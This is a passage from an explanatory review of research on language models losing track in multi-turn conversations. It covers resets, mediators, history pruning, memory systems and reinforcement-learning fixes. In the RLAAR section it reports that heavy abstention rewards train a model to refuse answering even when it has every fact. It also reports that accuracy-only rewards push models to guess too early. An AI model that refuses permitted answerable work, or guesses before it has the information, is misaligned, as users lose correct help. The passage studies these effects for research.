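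Much of the 35% fall in unreliability could also come from the number of runs, since the copied baseline used ten per instruction and ERGO used three. A model that succeeds half the time will almost always show both a success and a failure in ten runs. In three runs, it will give the same result every time in a quarter of cases and look perfectly reliable. Fewer runs would tend to lower measured aptitude, though, so they don't explain the gain in aptitude.

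A smaller comparison on Llama is more informative about timing because it tested several triggers for the same reset. On the actions task, ERGO gained 12.5 points over SHARDED, against 8.5 for a reset every five shards and 4.5 for random resets, and it used the fewest resets. On the database task, it gained 40 points against 26 for the fixed schedule, but used more than twice as many resets. The comparison had only 50 questions per task, so it is modest evidence that entropy is a good signal for when to reset.

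*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) retested ERGO on GPT-5-mini. The researchers chose around 20 questions per task that the model had often failed, kept each conversation fixed and regenerated only the end. With CONCAT as the ceiling, ERGO recovered all of the loss on math, 53% on code, 29% on database and between 17% and 33% on actions. The samples are small and contain only hard cases, but they make 80–90% recovery look optimistic as a general estimate.

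### A mediator between the user and the assistant

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a second model between the user and the assistant. This mediator reads the conversation and merges the user's requirements into one complete request, written in the user's voice. The assistant answers that request without the conversation history.

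The mediator follows a short set of rules drawn from past failures. In everyday use, the rules would come from people who fail, rephrase and eventually succeed. For the benchmark, the team took five problems from each task and removed them from the test. It paired a failed SHARDED conversation for each problem with the original one-message version, which the model could solve. Another model, the refiner, compared the pairs and wrote general rules for turning the failed conversation into the one-message version. Giving the mediator the raw pairs worked about as well as the rules but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

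The test covered code, database, actions and math tasks, with five runs per problem. Liu's team also put the shards in a logical order so that an odd sequence of facts would not by itself make a conversation confusing.

| | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator | Recovery, FULL as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

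(The FULL score for GPT-5.2 is the average of its task scores. The paper prints 92.7, which would make the recovery rate 55%.)

The mediator recovered a similar share for all three models, including DeepSeek, which reasons at length before answering. It also recovered 38% to 50% of the lost consistency across runs, which the team measured by the gap between the best and worst of five runs.

The recovery varied more by task, at 74% to 92% on actions but only 32% to 47% on database. Part of the gain on actions may come from more complete answers. *Agentic Context Management* notes that, on this task, models sometimes leave out tool calls they listed in an earlier reply, while the scorer expects the full list in the last one. An assistant given the whole request afresh has no earlier list to rely on.

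Every conversation uses the same type of simulated user, so the results provide little evidence about whether the mediator can learn individual people's habits. But they show that a model can often write a usable merged prompt from a conversation that has gone wrong.

### Can training close the gap without a mediator?

Liu and colleagues argue that neither scale nor training alone can close the gap. They begin by splitting the model's job into working out the user's intent, I, from the conversation, C, and then carrying it out:

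P(response | C) = Σ P(response | I) × P(I | C), summed over the possible intents

This holds only if the conversation no longer affects the model's answers once the intent is clear. The snowball results are evidence against that assumption, because GPT-4o did much worse when given the full list of requirements at the end of an old conversation than in a new one.

The next premise is that models already carry out clear requests well, so the drop in performance over several turns must come from trouble working out what the user wants. High single-turn scores support the claim about clear requests. The conclusion about intent rests on the doubtful assumption that the model's earlier replies don't also lower performance.

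The next part of the argument is that users write short, ambiguous messages that fit several intents, and no model can recover a detail that isn't there. This is true of many real conversations and of the early turns in a SHARDED one. But by the last turn the simulated user has supplied every shard, so the benchmark measures a loss that remains after the model has received the missing information.

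Liu and colleagues also argue that an uncertain model falls back on what an average user would want, and that larger models do so more strongly. As evidence, they cite a drop of about 60% for strong and weak models alike in Laban's experiment. But the average drop is 39%, and 60% is roughly the share of performance that models keep. The drops are indeed similar across models, which shows that current training leaves the same weakness in all of them, but not what different training could achieve.

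They conclude that the system needs outside information about how a particular user communicates. But the example rules they give are general, such as collecting the numbers the user gave and ignoring the assistant's replies. Such rules could hardly recover so much of the loss unless the conversation already contained the necessary information.

Training results contradict the conclusion more directly. *Found in Conversation* trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, without a stronger model as a teacher, and closed 75% to 100% of their gap to CONCAT on math. Training can evidently close most of the gap when the conversation contains everything the task needs. Liu's argument remains strong when users don't state their wishes and the model has to ask or draw on what it knows about them.

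### Direct tests of a model-written summary

A plain summary does much worse than a mediator. When Liu's team tried one on GPT-4o-mini, the average score rose only from 53.6 to 54.7, which closed 3% of the gap to FULL. A memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user reached 56.5, closing 9% of the gap. Both methods preserve information but don't turn it into a clear request.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* provides the closest test of the advice to consolidate and restart. In its method, AC3, a separate analyzer first writes a specification of the task using only the user's messages and the system prompt. The analyzer then compares the assistant's work with this specification. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the specification, a note of whatever the assistant got right, and the user's latest message.

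On the hard questions from the ERGO retest, the default version of this method, Gated Reset, gave these results with GPT-5-mini:

| | Old conversation | Rebuilt conversation | CONCAT | Recovery, CONCAT as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 60.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100% |
| Code | 15.8 | 64.4 | 68.4 | 92% |
| Database | 4.0 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 124% |
| Actions | 34.8 | 61.3 | 87.0 | 51% |

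Testing a remedy only on questions that a model has failed exaggerates its gain, because the model would get some of them right on a second try anyway. The researchers therefore also ran GPT-5.4-mini on complete sets of questions, using a version of the method with no limit on resets. Selection did not account for all of the gain, since the model's score still rose from 56.1 to 75.7 on all 107 database tasks, where CONCAT scored 63.6, and from 83.0 to 92.0 on all 100 code tasks.

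Some of the gain comes from extra problem-solving, though. In tests on three other models, 47% of the analyses for math already contained the answer, and the gain disappeared on questions whose analyses didn't. For code and database tasks, at most 1% of the analyses contained the answer, and the gain remained.

A faithful summary of the whole conversation did not help. On the same 107 database tasks, the score was 53.3 with one summarizing call per turn and 47.7 in a repeat, compared with 56.1 when the conversation was left unchanged. None of the 340 summaries pointed out a mistake by the assistant. A summary that accurately records a mistake such as "Jay needs 3 hours" carries it into the new conversation.

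The analyzer made the same kind of mistake when it could see the assistant's replies while writing the specification. Accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on math, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database. Instructing it to rely only on the user's requirements did not solve the problem. Each result comes from a single run on about 20 questions, but the drops are large. Users are probably safer copying their own messages into a new chat and asking for a merged prompt there than asking the model for a summary in the old chat. Liu's mediator read the replies and still recovered over half the loss, so hiding them may not always be necessary.

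Starting again can also discard information the task needs. In a simulated telecom help desk, where the agent's earlier messages contain the results of its diagnostic checks, rebuilding the conversation lowered three models' scores by 7 to 12 points. With 19 tasks and three runs, drops of that size could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain. Similarly, a new chat can't "sharpen sentence 2" of a draft unless the user includes the draft with the request.

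### When the system searches documents

A merged prompt also changes what a system looks up. Handa and Azad used 750 questions to separate the damage done by rewording from the damage done by spreading a question over several turns:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

The first difference is the loss from rewording, and the second is the loss from the extra turns. The table shows four of the seven search methods, with F1 scores averaged over ten models and five sets of questions. The system searched using all the user's messages so far.

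| Search method | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Loss from rewording | Loss from turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 (matches words) | 36.5 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 11.7 | −5.2 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 45.4 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| HippoRAG (extracts names first) | 45.6 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| ToG-2 (extracts names first) | 44.4 | 41.6 | 40.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

With BM25, the conversation (SHARDED) scored higher than the merged list. Each turn triggers a new search, and later searches can find documents that a single search on an awkward list misses. Counting the best of several attempts also raises the SHARDED score. Even so, pasting a list of fragments into a new chat may be poor advice for a system like this. The FULL scores suggest that it would be better to write the merged request as an ordinary question.

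Consolidation is still needed when search results are good. Among pairs of conversations where the search found every supporting document in both FULL and SHARDED, F1 was still 11.6 points lower in SHARDED. The loss ranged from 4 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19 for Qwen3-14B, so some models are much better than others at combining evidence from different turns.

When the system searched using only the latest message, Snowball recovered 94% to 117% of the loss relative to FULL for the methods that extract names or keywords first. It recovered 38% to 49% for three of the other methods and made BM25 worse. Recap showed the same pattern.

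### Calls, delay and cost

Restarting by hand requires one extra call if the model writes the merged prompt, plus time for the user to check it. The check is worthwhile because only the user knows what is missing.

ERGO adds two calls per reset, one to rewrite the prompt and one to answer it. It can detect a rise in entropy only after the model has written a reply, so when it resets, the user waits for the model to write three texts instead of one. Measuring entropy takes almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities. OpenAI's service supplied only the 20 highest probabilities for each token, which makes the measurement less precise.

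The mediator adds a call each time it rewrites the conversation, and the assistant can't begin until the mediator has finished. AC3 adds two or three calls per analyzed turn. Gated Reset limits the extra calls by skipping the opening turns and allowing at most three resets. On the full database set, it used 41% as many calls as the unlimited version and gained 17.8 points, compared with 19.6 for the unlimited version. In the telecom test, Gated Reset raised the cost of a run by about 20%.

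Of the remedies here, Plan-on-Graph takes the most computation. It is a search method in which a model breaks the question into parts and plans each step. Handa and Azad found that its score fell by only 2 F1 points from FULL to SHARDED when it could search with the whole conversation. But it averaged 47.5 model calls per SHARDED conversation for searching alone, compared with 6.9 for ToG-2, and its answers were among the least accurate of the search methods in the study.

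## Experiments that delete or condense the conversation history

A fresh start replaces the conversation once, usually after something has gone wrong. A chat system can also edit the history before every reply. The user may never notice, because the full conversation stays on the screen while the model works from a shorter version.

### What a system can keep between turns

| What the system keeps | Suspected cause it addresses | What can go wrong |
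| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole transcript | None | Old mistakes stay in the input |
| The user's messages only | Reliance on earlier attempts, long replies | Drafts, options and results in the replies disappear |
| The latest exchange only | Reliance on older attempts, long replies | Earlier requirements disappear |
| A running summary | Long replies, neglect of middle turns | Details disappear, and mistakes can survive |
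| A list of requirements | Reliance on earlier attempts, neglect of middle turns | Anything that isn't a requirement disappears |

Deleting a model's replies stops an early answer from influencing later ones, but none of these choices stops the model from answering too early. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that combines these choices by putting the user's standing instructions in a separate block and retrieving other parts of the conversation when they seem relevant.

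Jay's snowball problem shows how deletion can help. After four messages, the model has answered "3 hours." If the software then replaces every reply with a placeholder, the only substantive content in the model's last input is Jay's five facts. The model has no old solution to revise, so it is more likely to reach the correct answer.

Suppose a user asks for three bakery slogans, gets them, and writes "change the second option so that it mentions the price". If the model's replies have been deleted, it no longer has the second slogan and can only ask for it or invent a new one. A summary that reads "the assistant suggested three slogans" causes the same problem. Keeping the latest exchange would work here, but not if the user had asked about opening hours in between. *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (2026) tests for this kind of loss with pairs of conversations. In one,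 the user states a value directly, and in the other, the user accepts the model's earlier offer, so the value appears only in the model's message.

How often deletion helps therefore depends on how people use chatbots. SHARDED conversations can't show this because their simulated user only adds facts and never asks the model to change something it wrote.

### Removing replies from real conversations

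In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. GPT-5.2 and three freely downloadable models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) answered each user message from the second round on, once with the whole transcript and once with each of several shortened versions. GPT-5 compared the full-transcript answer with each shortened-version answer for quality and for staying on topic. One researcher checked 80 of its verdicts on each measure and agreed with more than 90%.

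The table shows for how many of the four models each shortened history did about as well as the whole transcript.

| History | Quality | On topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard here, since it includes cases where the confidence intervals for the two win rates were up to 10 percentage points apart. Even so, one-sentence summaries often beat the whole transcript, and they made the new answers about 25% shorter.

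Deleting the replies altogether gave worse results, but this depends on which model wrote them. In the main test, the replies came from the original chatbots, such as GPT-4. When the history contained each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better without them. This may be because a small model loses less by discarding its own replies than by discarding GPT-4's.

GPT-5 also sorted the user messages by how much they depended on the conversation. It classed 36.4% as new requests that the model could answer from the current message alone. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without concrete feedback. A model can follow some feedback, such as "use Python instead of Java", without the old reply, at least if it still has the original request, but it needs the draft to write a more inviting opening. On both kinds of follow-up, answers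 written without the old replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. So a model can answer somewhat more than a third of later messages without its earlier replies, but probably not the large majority.

The conversations include real examples of both cases above. One user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method by writing "use t-SNE instead". When the history included the old code, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new program and introduced a bug. It avoided the bug when the old code was removed. Another user asked for references and then complained that "the second one is not working", which makes no sense without the list of references.

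Huang and colleagues call the first kind of error context pollution. Another model flagged it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. For the 96 cases of the three most common types, the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and every flagged error disappeared. I would be cautious about this result, because a model can't copy a UMAP setting from a random piece of code, and some of the errors would probably have gone away on a second try with the history unchanged.

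The team also ran the 103 split GSM8K problems from Laban's benchmark, and deleting the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. The test may understate the benefit, because the placeholders came with an instruction to focus only on the user's latest message. That instruction is unhelpful when the latest message gives only one detail of the problem, such as that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. However, deletion changed math scores only slightly in Li and colleagues' larger test, so the gain on math seems to vary between models.

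Some messages depend on the model's earlier replies and others don't, so Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would need them. This selective approach kept over 99% of the full transcript's performance but still used 87% of the tokens. The classifier's predictions were weak, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.61.

### Replacing one reply at a time

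The September 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which replaced all the old replies with "Acknowledged", also tested which individual replies matter. The researchers chose 237 SHARDED conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than in FULL. In each, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and replayed the user's later messages while the model wrote new replies. They repeated this for each of the other replies, about six per conversation.

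Replacing a reply improved the final score in 31.5% of cases, made no difference in 57.6% and lowered it in 10.8%, so roughly a third of the original replies had been harmful.

The share of useful replies is hard to judge from these figures because every conversation chosen from the right-or-wrong tasks had already scored zero, so no replacement could lower its score. All the losses must therefore come from table captions and summaries, where about a third of replacements lowered the score. A model revising a caption or summary often seems to benefit from its previous draft. The drop in code scores when all the replies were replaced also suggests that earlier replies can help. The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all its replies were removed, while the other four models' scores rose.

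In 48% of the right-or-wrong conversations, replacing a single reply turned a failure into a success. This figure overstates how often one bad reply caused the failure, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed. Results also varied between runs. When the team reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 shifted the outcome in the same direction in all three runs.

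The study found no simple rule for identifying harmful replies. Replacing early replies helped slightly more often, but distance from the final message made almost no difference. In Qwen3-14B, the only model the team examined internally, harmful replies did not receive more attention (the weight the model gives each part of its input) than harmless ones. A rule such as "delete everything older than three turns" would therefore remove both useful and harmful replies.

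### MT-OSC: condensing in the background

A system can also rewrite the history so that the user's facts survive and most of the model's text doesn't. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, do this with two components. The condenser is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, that shortens old exchanges. The decider is a simple rule that blocks the condenser when shortening looks risky. In the main version, they work like this:

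1. The chat model answers the first four messages with the ordinary transcript.
2. During the fifth turn, the decider checks those four exchanges. If it allows condensing, the condenser rewrites them in the background as one user message and one short reply.
3. On the sixth turn, the chat model receives the condensed pair and the fifth exchange in full.
4. After the seventh exchange, the history again contains four pairs, counting the condensed one. The condenser merges them during the eighth turn, and the chat model uses the result from the ninth.

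The condenser's prompt includes worked examples of when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge messages and when to drop them. The decider compares the words in the model's replies, ignoring common words and words the user has already used. It blocks condensing if the replies share more than 20% of their remaining words and the user's messages exceed 1,000 tokens. Heavy repetition in a long exchange suggests the conversation keeps returning to the same material.

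In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how far Elvis is from his house, then explains that Elvis drove west for 5 hours and turned around. The chat model guesses a speed of 60 miles an hour and answers 300 miles. An ordinary summary records the guessed speed as part of what the user said. The condenser leaves the guess out of the user's message, but the shortened reply still mentions 300 miles, so the mistake remains but is no longer mixed with the facts the user gave.

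Singh and colleagues tested 13 models on conversations of at least six turns. The table shows accuracy averaged over four tasks: split math, code and actions problems, and a task in which the model must keep applying an instruction from the first message.

| Model | Whole transcript | MT-OSC | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 82% | +10 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70% | 77% | +7 |
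| GPT-5 | 85% | 89% | +4 |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 79% | +4 |
| Grok 4 | 78% | 81% | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 89% | +3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 88% | +3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81% | 84% | +3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 88% | +3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 86% | +2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83% | 84% | +1 |
| GPT-oss (two sizes) | 77%, 80% | 76%, 83% | −1, +3 |

Most of the gain came from actions, where the average score rose from 67% to 74%, and code, where it rose from 76% to 81%. Math scores rose by only one point. Singh and colleagues did not run FULL or CONCAT, so estimating how much of the loss was recovered requires Laban's FULL scores. Measured against those, GPT-4o recovered about a third of its loss on actions and a tenth on math. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different sets of conversations. Both studies count a correct answer at any turn as a success on these split problems.

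The averages leave out a task on which condensing did harm, in which the user supplies a document in the first message and then asks ten questions about it. Ratings out of 10 fell for all 13 models, from 8.67 to 8.01 on average, probably because the condensed version drops details that a later question needs. The decider is supposed to prevent this, and it did on other tasks, blocking condensing in every table-caption and summary conversation. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B's caption score fell from 0.18 to 0.09 and its summary score from 0.13 to 0.08.

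The headline saving of 72% applies to the history in ten-turn chats. The average saving across the tasks where the condenser ran was 41%. Neither figure includes the tokens the condenser uses, which offset much of the saving in short chats. The condenser works during the next turn, so the user doesn't wait for it.

To test the effect of irrelevant turns, the researchers repeated some of the user's messages, inserted fillers such as "Um", or added on-topic remarks that didn't help with the task. The on-topic remarks lowered accuracy by about 8% when the model received the whole transcript, compared with 2.5% to 3% for the other two. MT-OSC scored about 4 points higher than the whole transcript with repetition or filler, and 7 points higher with the on-topic remarks. It kept its lead as the number of distracting turns rose from one to five. These results support condensing more convincingly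 than the small gains on clean conversations, because real users also send irrelevant messages.

Dropping old turns worked less well than condensing them or keeping them all. When the software kept only the last four exchanges, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on actions, compared with 61.5% with the whole transcript and 69.2% with MT-OSC. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that the latest exchange was usually enough, because many messages in real chats stand alone, while a split problem needs facts from every turn.

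### SeDT: labelling turns by importance

*SeDT* keeps the whole history and adds a score to each of the user's messages. It prints numbers and labels in the prompt and relies on the model to use them, without changing how the model processes text.

Each message first gets a relevance score:

relevance = 0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.2 × shared words + 0.2 × position

The first two terms compare the message with a fixed description of the goal, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer". The position term is highest for middle turns, to counter the neglect of those turns. For each message, the software then adds its relevance to that of all later messages and prints the total beside it. It raises the last message's total to at least the average. It labels messages with above-average relevance CONFIRMED and the others UNCERTAIN.

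One of the problems asks what percentage of a dance class chose hip-hop. The class has 20 students, of whom 20% chose contemporary and 25% of the remainder chose jazz. The rest chose hip-hop.

| Message | Relevance | Printed total | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What percentage chose hip-hop? | .15 | 1.03 | UNCERTAIN |
| There are 20 students | .24 | .88 | CONFIRMED |
| 20% chose contemporary | .28 | .64 | CONFIRMED |
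| 25% of the remainder chose jazz | .24 | .36 | CONFIRMED |
| The rest chose hip-hop | .12 | .61 | UNCERTAIN |

The labels are strange because the question and the fact that connects it to the numbers are marked UNCERTAIN, while the number of students, which doesn't affect the answer, is marked CONFIRMED. The printed totals mostly fall from one message to the next because each total covers fewer messages than the last.

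The scores still improved. They are averages over actions, math and code, with five runs per problem. The FULL scores come from Laban's experiment.

| | FULL | SHARDED | SeDT | Recovery, FULL as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.0 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 44% |

Recovery was highest on actions, at 55% to 79%, and lower on math (31% to 46%) and code (18% to 50%). Unreliability fell in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, but only by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

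It is doubtful that the weighting explains the improvement. On 25 math problems with GPT-4o-mini, the full method scored 68.0 and a version using random numbers scored 60.8. Each of the three signals on its own did worse than random numbers, at 56.8 to 60.0. The researchers also used these 25 problems to check their choice of weights, which favors the full method. SeDT also resembles a recap, because it presents the labelled history on the final turn, and in Laban's test a recap without weights recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss. Testing a recap without labels on the same problems would show whether the scores improve the results.

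### Memory: knowing a fact and using it

Agents that work with someone over weeks can't resend every conversation, so many of them store notes and look them up later. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a plain search of the original messages. On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, the best memory system scored 64.0% and the best plain search 78.0%. On a second set, BEAM-100K, they scored 53.9% and 56.2%. A model given up to 100,000 tokens of raw history scored only 22.2% on LongMemEval-S and 24.4% on BEAM-100K.

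Four of the six systems scored well below the raw messages even when the researchers gave the model exactly the right notes, so the notes themselves had lost information. The slowest system took over three and a half hours to process one conversation. Searching only the user's messages worked about as well as searching both sides of the conversation on BEAM-100K, but scored 6 points lower on LongMemEval-S in the main comparison.

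Most of these questions test whether the system can find a fact. A SHARDED conversation also requires the model to apply every fact to one task, and a model can find a fact without applying it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measured this difference with 1,000 user preferences. For each preference, the system was asked about it directly and, separately, given a request where it should matter. For example, a system might correctly report a user's peanut allergy when asked, but still recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts.

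Given the whole history, GPT-4o-mini recalled 84% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but it acted on only 16% of the preferences it could recall, averaged over stated and implied ones. Mem0, which extracts and stores short facts, raised that share to 55%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history did best of the 16 systems, at about two-thirds. This test is harder than SHARDED in one respect, since the model has to notice that an old remark bears on a new request. Still, it shows that a good memory score is weak evidence that an agent will follow accumulated requirements.

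In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested memory on math problems split across turns. At each turn, the model receives the question, its own notes and one new fact, and rewrites the notes in at most 256 tokens. It then answers from the question and the final notes, without seeing the conversation. For Jay's problem, good notes would record the rates and the target of 60 and leave out his sister. Notes that recorded only "3 hours" would be useless once the melting rate arrived.

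Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 20% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen3-4B solved 37%. After training that rewarded only a correct final answer, they solved 80% and 88%. Both models are small, and the task is somewhat easier than SHARDED because the question reappears at every turn. Irrelevant passages still lowered the trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy, from 64% to 44% on a harder set of math problems when four of them separated each fact from the next.

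The notes seem to explain only part of the improvement. Even when given all the earlier facts in full, the models trained to keep notes beat models trained on the full history by 15 to 36 points. They apparently learned something about combining facts that remained useful without the notes.

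## Training experiments that reward correct answers and waiting

Unlike reminders, merged prompts and edited histories, training changes the model itself, so it could improve an ordinary conversation without extra software. Luo and colleagues' note-keeping models improved when trained with a reward only for a correct final answer. Other studies also reward the model for waiting, or for recovering from an answer it gave too early.

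### How reinforcement learning treats a conversation

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Researchers call the model at its current stage of training the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt, which here usually means a whole conversation with a scripted or simulated user. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make replies like those in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

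Most of the studies below use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model works through Jay's snowball problem in four separate conversations and only one ends with the correct answer, 5 hours. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The successful conversation is 0.75 above average and the other three are 0.25 below. GRPO usually divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group. It then makes every token the model wrote more likely if it came from the successful conversation and less likely if it came from one of the others.

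This method gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. If the model answered "3 hours" at the fourth turn of the successful conversation and corrected itself at the fifth, training strengthens the wrong answer along with the right one. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes the same problem with clarifying questions, where a useful question and a redundant one get equal credit if they occur in the same rollout. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives each question its own reward, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

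Early in training, the model often fails all four attempts at problems with many shards, which require long conversations. Every reward then equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from those attempts.

### Why a reward for correct answers can encourage guessing

A reply such as "I need to know more" never earns a reward for accuracy, but a guess occasionally does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* that this teaches a model to attempt a full solution at every turn. Even when the software grades only the last reply, the model can't predict which reply will be last, so it is safest to answer every time.

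Their own test supports this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on sharded conversations with a reward for accuracy alone, and it then correctly abstained on 17.4% of incomplete problems, down from 23.0%. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ICPO* that ordinary reinforcement learning on complete math problems made Qwen2.5 models more likely to answer incomplete ones directly.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how usefully they respond when a problem lacks a necessary fact. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 after it was trained only on complete problems. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, its score also fell, but its refusal rate rose slightly. The training may therefore have weakened the model's tendency to ask useful questions more than its tendency to refuse.

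Training that rewards only accuracy still helps models in multi-turn conversations. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's SHARDED performance from 58.8% to 64.3% of its CONCAT performance, even though the model abstained less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on sharded math from 35.4% to 47.2%, probably because the model got better at math.

### RLAAR: a reward for abstaining

Li and colleagues' method, RLAAR, adds a reward for holding back when facts are missing. It uses three kinds of rollout:

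- The model gets the whole problem in one message and has to solve it.
- The model gets all the shards, one per turn, and has to solve the problem after the last one.
- The model gets only some of the shards, one per turn, and has to abstain in its last reply.

The rewards are simple:

accuracy reward = 1 if the last reply solves the problem, otherwise 0

abstention reward = 1 if the last reply contains the word "Abstain", otherwise 0

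The accuracy reward applies when the model has received the whole problem, and the abstention reward applies when the conversation stops early. Only the last reply receives a reward, but a conversation can stop after any message, so the model gets the most reward by abstaining until it has everything it needs.

The abstention reward treats every shortened conversation as unsolvable, but some can still be solved. For example, the snowball problem has the same answer without the shard about Jay's sister.

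The abstention ratio, m, sets the share of multi-turn rollouts that stop early. It can't be too high, or a model will earn more reward by always abstaining than by always answering. Roughly, a model that solves a share p of the complete conversations earns an average reward of (1 − m) × p if it always answers and m if it always abstains. Qwen3-1.7B solved 44% of sharded math problems before training, so always abstaining earns it more once m exceeds about 0.31. The ideal policy does better than either, but abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems.

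The team's results on Qwen3-1.7B fit this calculation fairly well:

| Abstention ratio | SHARDED as a share of CONCAT | Correct abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0 | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.2 | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 0.4 | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At a ratio of 0.5, the model abstains so readily that it often fails to answer even when it has all the facts. The team chose 0.1 as the default. By the same arithmetic, a stronger model should tolerate a higher ratio, but the team tested different ratios only on this small model.

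RLAAR also uses a curriculum, which starts with short conversations and lengthens them as the model improves:

1. The model trains on problems in a single message. The software averages its recent rewards and sets a pass mark at 80% of that average. An average of 0.75, for example, gives a pass mark of 0.60.
2. The model moves to conversations with two shards. When its average reward reaches the pass mark, it moves to three shards, and so on up to five.
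3. The model trains for another 100 steps on conversations of random length.

Qwen3-1.7B's SHARDED performance was 71.9% of its CONCAT performance with the curriculum and 63.2% without it. A pass mark of 90% did about as well as one of 80%, but the model took 470 steps to get through the lengths instead of 90 steps. A pass mark of 60% gave only 40.9%, which the team attributes to moving on too quickly. That doesn't explain why it did so much worse than no curriculum, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

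### How much RLAAR recovers

The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 math problems and 1,000 programming problems, then tested them on four of Laban's tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the headline result is a rise from 62.6% to 75.1% in SHARDED performance as a share of CONCAT. The remaining gap shrank from 37.4 points to 24.9, so RLAAR closed a third of it, provided that the CONCAT scores stayed the same. They did, almost exactly:

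| Qwen3-8B | CONCAT, before | CONCAT, after | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after | Recovery, CONCAT before training as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 88.4 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 60% |
| Code | 60.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 44.8 | 39% |
| Database | 76.0 | 77.6 | 46.1 | 63.2 | 57% |
| Actions | 99.0 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 8% |
| Average | 80.9 | 81.4 | 50.6 | 60.6 | 33% |

The large gain on database queries is encouraging because the training data contained none. The method hardly helped on actions, which were also absent from the training data. Average recovery over the four tasks was 28% for Qwen3-1.7B and 50% for Qwen2.5-7B. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies left its ratio almost unchanged.

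Qwen3-8B's rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed an intention to abstain, and agreed with human labels on at least 92 of 100 math examples for each of the two models checked. In one problem, a user asks how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. An untrained model assumes Steve wants ten plants, keeps answering as more facts arrive, and ends with the wrong number. The trained model abstains until it is told how many tomatoes a vine produces, then correctly answers 21.

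RLAAR achieved these gains even though the benchmark's scoring favors models that answer at every turn, as Li and colleagues point out.

### ICPO: rewarding any reply that isn't an answer

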